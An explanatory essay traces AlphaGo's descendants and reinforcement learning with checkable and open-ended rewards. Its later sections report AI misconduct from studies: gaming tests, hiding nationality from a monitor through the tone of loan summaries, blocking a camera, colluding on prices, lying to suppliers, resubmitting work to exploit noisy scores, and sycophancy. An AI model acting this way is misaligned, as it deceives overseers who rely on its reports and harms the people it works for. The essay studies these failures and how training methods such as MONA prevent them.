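DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it learned by self-play to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among expert players on the Gravon website. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined self-play with search and reached what they call a "vastly superhuman" level for a few thousand dollars.

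Training a program to play real-time strategy games well now takes less computing too. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league of varied opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained without a league. Generals.io is a simpler game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. The program played only against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores correspond to Elo leads of about 180 and 100 points, far smaller than the gap in Go.

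At first, wins were too rare to learn from, because a program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in stages to the normal 17 or more. This is a practical way to handle getting only one reward in a thousand steps, but it requires a simulator that lets someone move the bases.

Diplomacy is a board game about alliances for seven players. In a two-player game that treats both sides alike, some strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, and self-play can approach it. That guarantee doesn't hold with seven players, and a program that has practised only with copies of itself may misjudge its human allies. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined strategic planning with a language model that negotiated, and competed successfully against people. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues,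 2025) describes a language model that outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data, but the work covers choosing moves for armies and fleets, not negotiation. General-purpose language models can now play the whole game, including negotiations, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) estimates that smaller ones cost about $1 a game to run. But that test compares models with each other, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that they can negotiate rather differently from people.

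### An algorithm as a series of moves

Other problems have no opponent, and the task is to find something that works. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for an algorithm into a one-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, to play it.

Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers spend a lot of their time multiplying them. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of more additions. One of his seven products is

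(*a*₁ + *a*₄) × (*b*₁ + *b*₄)

where the *a*s and *b*s are the entries of the two matrices, numbered row by row. He adds this product into the first and fourth entries of the answer. Three lists describe the step completely: *u* = (1,0,0,1) for the *a*s, *v* = (1,0,0,1) for the *b*s and *w* = (1,0,0,1) for the answer.

The game starts from a three-dimensional table *T* of zeros and ones that records which products of entries belong in which part of the answer. A move consists of choosing three lists, and it changes the table to

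*T* − *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w*

where the ⊗ signs mean multiplying every entry of each list by every entry of the others. When the table contains only zeros, the moves add up to a correct multiplication algorithm, and each move is one multiplication. The player gets −1 per move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the schoolbook method −8. A player that runs out of moves gets a further penalty based on what remains in the table.

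AlphaTensor chooses its moves by nearly the same rule as AlphaGo Zero, with three main changes. One is that its network proposes a sample of the possible moves, because there are usually more than 10^12 of them. Another is that the program also learned from 5 million artificial examples. Breaking a table into a few moves is hard, but Fawzi and colleagues could easily make as many solved examples as they wanted by picking some moves and adding them up.

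The last difference from AlphaGo Zero is how AlphaTensor values a position. AlphaGo Zero's search averages its evaluations, because a Go player has to do well in the game at hand. AlphaTensor's search gives more weight to the best outcomes a position might lead to. Failed attempts don't matter if one attempt finds a better algorithm, since anyone can then check it and reuse it.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. The new method works in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the number of multiplications falls to (47/49)^5 of what Strassen's method needs, a reduction of about 19%. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor improved on the best known method for several matrix sizes.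 For example, it reduced the multiplications needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Fewer multiplications don't always mean a faster program. When Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to the reward, AlphaTensor found methods that used more additions than Strassen's but ran faster on a particular chip. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on another. Even with a goal a computer could check, the researchers chose what to score, and that choice affected which algorithms AlphaTensor found.

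### A proof as a series of moves

Lean is a programming language for mathematics that checks every step of a proof. Its users build proofs with commands called tactics, such as "split this into two cases". *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats each tactic as a move. A position is the list of known facts and the statements left to prove. The paper's system, AlphaProof, receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, and an attempt ends when Lean accepts the proof or the computing budget runs out.

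Some tactics split a goal into several parts, and the proof fails unless every part succeeds. This is similar to facing an opponent in Go, where a winning move has to work against every reply. AlphaProof scores such a position by its longest branch. If the parts need 4, 7 and 5 more steps, the value is −7 rather than the total, −16. This favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

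AlphaProof needed a supply of problems because mathematics has no equivalent of Go's empty board, from which self-play can reach every position. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

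AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs. After that, it learned from its own attempts.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also train further before answering. It generates easier, more general and otherwise related versions of the problem, learns to prove those, and returns to the original. The table shows how often it solved past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

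| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From top to bottom, the computation rises 360,000-fold and the success rate roughly doubles.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it matched the score of a silver medallist. AlphaProof took two to three days per problem, while contestants have a few hours. People translated the problems into the formal language Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them.

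The system solved neither of the combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things. Even with the extra training, it solved only 20% of the past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra. An exact win signal therefore does not make every part of a field equally easy to learn.

People can follow AlphaProof's finished proofs line by line because a proof has to contain its own justification. A value network's estimate contains no such justification, and after ten years nobody can show step by step that move 37 was good.

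Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Hubert and colleagues wrote that research mathematics requires building new theories as well as solving problems, and that giving AI a sense of what is interesting or beautiful remains an open question.

### Training language models on checkable answers

Most language models that solve mathematics problems write in ordinary language rather than Lean. Developers train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the basic form, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

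In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every word of the right attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that comparing attempts this way replaces the value network.

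This is very close to the policy-gradient stage of the 2016 AlphaGo, which reinforced every move of a won game, good or bad. It is less like AlphaGo Zero, whose search produced a better choice at each move for the network to learn from. The standard method has no tree search, so the model gets something better to imitate only if one of its own attempts succeeds. Within a single answer, a model can try an approach, notice an error and start again, which is a kind of search that nobody programmed.

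Training on problems a computer can check also involves no opponent. Self-play always produces a winner, but if a model fails all eight of its attempts at a problem, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a success. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers have to keep finding ones of the right difficulty.

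The checks also vary in quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where a program can test success, and warns that a model may pass a weak set of tests with incorrect code. Lean checks every step of a proof, while program tests usually cover a few inputs and matching a final answer doesn't check the reasoning.

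### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new. The best-known doubts come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compares models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models did better when *k* was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that training makes good answers more frequent without extending what the model can do.

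A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model never solves B.

This measure matters for goals a computer can check, because a checker can pick the one right answer out of 200. But the reasoning behind the conclusion about new abilities would also imply that AlphaGo Zero gained none. A Go network with random weights gives every legal move some probability, so it could already have produced every game AlphaGo Zero ever played. However, a particular series of 100 moves, each with a probability of 1 in 250, comes up about once in 10^240 attempts. AlphaGo Zero reached such games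 because each improvement made the next one likely enough to find. The useful question about language models is whether their training can keep building on its own improvements in the same way, or stops once it has collected whatever the base model could find in a few hundred attempts.

Experiments on small, artificial tasks have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 41, one solution is (5 × 7) + (2 × 3). The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and with arrangements of steps they had not seen. They learned balanced solutions like the one above before deeply nested ones like 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)), and remained unreliable on some of the nested ones.

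That looks like combining old skills into new ones, but models may first need to see examples of skills being combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each problem depends on the previous answer. Models that had first studied worked examples of two-part chains learned from rewards to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that knew the individual steps but had seen no chains didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which rewards alone taught models to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is closer to *Select and Improve*. It found that training on separate skills was not enough and that models had to practise tasks that combined them.

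These results fit together fairly well if training needs an occasional success to build on. A model that sometimes chains two steps can get better at it and eventually happen to chain three, but if it never chains two, training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can push a model past its base version. Straka and colleagues moved the bases closer together to make those first successes possible, and AlphaProof's easier versions of a hard problem serve a similar purpose.

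### Which systems descend from AlphaGo

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and the description above supports this. AlphaTensor is arguably just as direct a descendant. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, is an author of both the AlphaProof and AlphaTensor papers.

He also traces two more famous systems to AlphaGo: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which writes algorithms. Sarah Dean, the Cornell teacher who called scale the only problem with Go, does not trace them to AlphaGo. Her view better fits how the two systems work. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it didn't use self-play or a tree of moves. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes DeepMind's description of AlphaEvolve as "an evolutionary coding agent powered by large language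 models". AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score best and has a language model rewrite them, a method with roots much older than AlphaGo.

Hassabis's claim of descent is better supported if it means that people, money and confidence carried over from AlphaGo. He writes that when AlphaGo won in Seoul, he knew the technology was ready for science. His claim is hard to assess for current language models, because he doesn't say which techniques they share with the earlier systems. He says that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that one reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo".

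## What happens when the goal is open-ended

AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof all learned from a program that checked whether they had succeeded. Nobody has such a program for running a company or choosing a research project, so developers who want to train a system on these goals need another source of reward. They can have a judge reward each step that seems sensible, or they can wait and reward the outcome.

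Training a system on approval tends to limit it to strategies the judge can recognise. If professionals had graded AlphaGo's moves during training, they would probably have marked down moves like move 37, and the policy network would have learned to avoid them. AlphaGo would then have played few of the games that showed such moves could work. The win signal rewarded these moves even though nobody could explain them.

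Rewarding outcomes lets a system find strategies people haven't thought of, but the outcome has to come soon enough to learn from, and the system must not be able to fake it. A company's profit over ten years comes too late. Its quarterly profit comes soon enough, but a system managing the company can raise it by skipping maintenance, and training would reinforce that.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use move 37 to explain the problem. The reward in Go is exact, so a strategy that keeps winning is good whether or not anyone understands it. If the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that people don't understand could be a discovery, or it could be a bad strategy that leads to situations the reward's designers never thought about. People can't reliably tell which it is, or even notice that they need to check.

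### What a flawed measure costs

Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 options whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it can measure the values exactly, it picks the best option, which is worth 3.24 on average.

Now suppose it sees only a score, which is the true value plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest one averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since values and errors vary equally, half of a high score is real on average and half is luck. The choice looks worth 4.6 and delivers 2.3. For errors with standard deviation *σ*, it looks worth

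3.24 × √(1 + *σ*²)

and delivers

3.24 / √(1 + *σ*²).

With *σ* = 3, the choice looks worth about 10 and delivers 1.

In this example the planner still gains by considering more options. That can change if the errors have heavier tails, meaning most are small but a few are very large. Suppose the score is exact for 99% of options, and the other 1% have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Over all the options, the standard deviation of the errors is still 1.

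| Errors in the score | Best of 10 looks worth | Best of 10 delivers | Best of 1,000 looks worth | Best of 1,000 delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1% of options, standard deviation 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 0.2 |

When a planner considers ten options, usually none has an enormous error in its score. When it considers a thousand, about ten do, and one of those nearly always gets the top score. Searching more options therefore leads the planner to a much worse choice, which looks far better to anyone who sees only the score.

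Training by reward makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, so it has a similar effect to choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. When a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, researchers call it reward hacking. A system that searches for high scores tends to find the errors in its own reward, much as the attacker that beat KataGo found positions that KataGo badly misjudged.

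### Reward models, rubrics and AI judges

The most common substitute for a win signal is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers fit a network *r* so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The network can then score any number of new answers without further human comparisons.

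Human preferences are only a proxy for what is true or useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which language models trained on human feedback learn to tell users what they want to hear. The UK government's AI Security Institute wants researchers to build better tests of reward models, including for tasks without a single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice.

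A graded rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions, and the reward is the total score. A rubric for a business plan might give two points for a realistic estimate of costs and one for naming the main competitors. Small questions are easier to answer consistently, and flattery earns no points if the rubric is written carefully. But a rubric can reward only what its author thought of. A 2015 rubric for Go openings would probably have taken points off for a shoulder hit as far from the edge as move 37.

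An AI model can also do the grading, which makes it practical to use judgements in training. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that its AI reviewer of research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". AI judges may also miss the same errors as the systems they grade, especially if both learned from similar data. Similarly, both copies of KataGo misjudged rings of stones in self-play.

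### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a compromise called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*,*a*) + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judge's opinion, so the system maximises

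*r*(*s*,*a*) + *A*(*s*,*a*)

where *A* is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the judge. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later cheat, because the reward for the cheat never reaches that step. AlphaGo's training did the opposite, since the result of each game affected every move in it.

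Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. Neither reward depended on whether the tests were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. Under MONA, the model received the same two rewards, but passing the tests no longer affected how it learned to write them. It wrote better programs, even though it earned lower rewards.

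(The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.)

In another experiment, the model rewrote made-up loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

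Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it listed her as English and nothing else changed, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor caught almost none of this. Swapping the nationalities in test applications caused the model to make many more wrong decisions, which shows that it was using them. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap made no difference.

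The last experiment used longer plans in a simple grid puzzle. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the judge's estimates, the agent had to optimise over more steps to solve the puzzle. But even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for the agent to solve it and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

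The judge must not base its approval on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on this in the loan task, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and using the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal the nationality to the frozen copy, again through the tone of the summary.

These experiments are small. The language model took only two steps per task, and the researchers designed each setting so that cheating was possible. The experiments show that MONA can stop a particular kind of cheating, but they don't measure how much useful strategy a real business would lose by using it.

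According to the paper, MONA would make a move like move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn. A judge could now approve that move with KataGo's help, but KataGo learned its judgement from the results of millions of games. Nobody can train an equivalent judge for a goal without such results.

MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Longer steps give the system more freedom, but they are harder to judge, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that people can still evaluate accurately. They suggest that a judge could put far more work into an evaluation than is possible in real time, for example by setting up a prediction market or a research project. That might let the judge recognise more strategies, but it would slow training.

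In 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that a system trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

### Vending machines run by models

Several companies have tested how language models run a small business over a long period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The score is the average of five runs.

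Vending-Bench has a long horizon, but it removes much of the difficulty of an open-ended goal because money is easy to count. If a model earns less than it could have, the scoring isn't the cause. When Andon Labs introduced this version, it calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, far more than any model was making at the time. It thought models were getting better at staying coherent over the year but still lacked some of the analytical skills needed for a top score.

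In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition changes what a machine can earn, so this balance isn't comparable with the $63,000.

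According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and also lied to suppliers. The balance didn't record any of this, but a human owner would care, if only because price-fixing is illegal and suppliers remember who lied to them. The winning model's plan may therefore have been a bad one for the business that the score stands for.

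This was a test, not a training run, so it doesn't show that rewarding the balance made the model dishonest. But a developer who did train models on the balance would reinforce whatever the winning model had done, including its lies.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let a model run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could find suppliers, answer customers and manage stock, but the first phase was not profitable. Mistakes accumulated, and customers could talk the model into discounts. Avoiding these problems doesn't require planning years ahead. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

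### Research tasks at OpenAI

Research inside an AI company is harder to score than running a vending machine, and companies now delegate a lot of it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures the results, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. The agents finished an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

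If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A rate of 46% on three-hour tasks would then imply about 21% on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI found 35% for the longer band. The March figures also exceed the prediction, at 13% rather than 5%. Success seems to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because agents notice and repair some of their errors. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hand over a six-hour task only when it looks straightforward. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October, so the increase in success rates over that period doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone.

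Success varied even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Yet a program can test whether code works and how fast it runs, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. A goal that is easy to check evidently doesn't guarantee success, and a task that involves judgement may be quite easy if the same few problems keep coming up.

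Finishing a task that a researcher has chosen is also different from choosing it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

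The Rundown AI also describes a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The same speed-up may not occur in research with less clearly defined goals.

### Testing ideas and judging them on paper

Two studies from August 2026 compared people and models at AI safety research. Models did better than people in the study where they could test their ideas against benchmarks, but worse in the one where they had to judge research proposals on paper.

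In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and making things up. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the results so far, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score.

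For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise a method after seeing its score, while each researcher had one try. This mattered more because the score was a geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one of them unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea passed that check and scored above zero, though an agent with the same flawed first idea could have fixed it an hour later.

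As in the proxy calculation, some of the agents' winning score was luck, because it was the highest of roughly 150. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above the average. Some agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

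Luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods usually also worked in separate conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks probably helped. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. In the earlier calculation, averaging four scores with independent errors would halve the error and raise what the choice delivers from 2.3 to 2.9, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share.

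The agents won mostly by trying and refining many variations, and seldom with a strange new strategy like move 37. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the scores were as good or better. In the separate conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

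*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge a research idea before anyone tries it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

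Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models, and the human lead may be smaller or larger than it looks. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those belong to the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. If so, the models have a specific bias that developers might be able to fix, rather than a general lack of judgement.

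The gap could matter a lot to anyone choosing among many ideas. In the proxy calculation, a judge whose errors vary as much as the true values picks the better of two random options 75% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time has errors three times as large, and that judge's top pick from 1,000 options has a true value of 1.0 instead of 2.3. These figures only roughly describe *TASTE*, because its pairs exclude close calls and its answers are researchers' opinions.

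Opinions are a weak standard for judging strategy beyond human understanding. If a model preferred a proposal that researchers disliked but that would have worked very well, *TASTE* would count that preference as an error. A reader on the LessWrong forum also doubts that the paper's judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

Other tests of research judgement have similar limits. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. To check whether the models had found good ideas that people overlooked, experts reviewed proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human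 paper did worst. This is evidence that the models had not found such ideas, but the judges were human and might also have rejected move 37.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention a more optimistic analysis, which concluded that AI's taste in experiments already exceeds that of human experts.

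### Planning, the signal, or both

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study didn't need to judge untested ideas well, because each test took only half an hour of training. *TASTE* removes the tests, leaving only the judgement. AlphaGo could test moves in its search and judge positions with a value network trained on millions of finished games. Research has no comparable record of results, especially for projects that take years. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. This model's role in research would be roughly that of the value network in Go, but people would first have to supply enough finished experiments to train it.

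The evidence suggests that planning is weak in some cases and the signal in others. Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn suggests a weakness in planning or analysis, because the score was simple and exact. In the MONA experiments, the problem was the signal. The system that planned across both steps earned more reward but wrote worse programs, so better planning would have made the programs worse.

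The two weaknesses also affect each other. A system that gets a quick, reliable score can practise until its planning improves, as the programs did in Go. Without such a score, it has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. In an unpredictable world, even good planning may help less the further ahead the system plans.

A direct test would carry out both projects in many pairs like those in *TASTE* and check whether the researchers or the models more often chose the more successful one. If the models chose better, agreement with experts would be the wrong target for training, and if they chose worse, the results could help train better judges. People would have to decide what counts as success for a safety project, and they might have to wait years to learn which projects succeeded.
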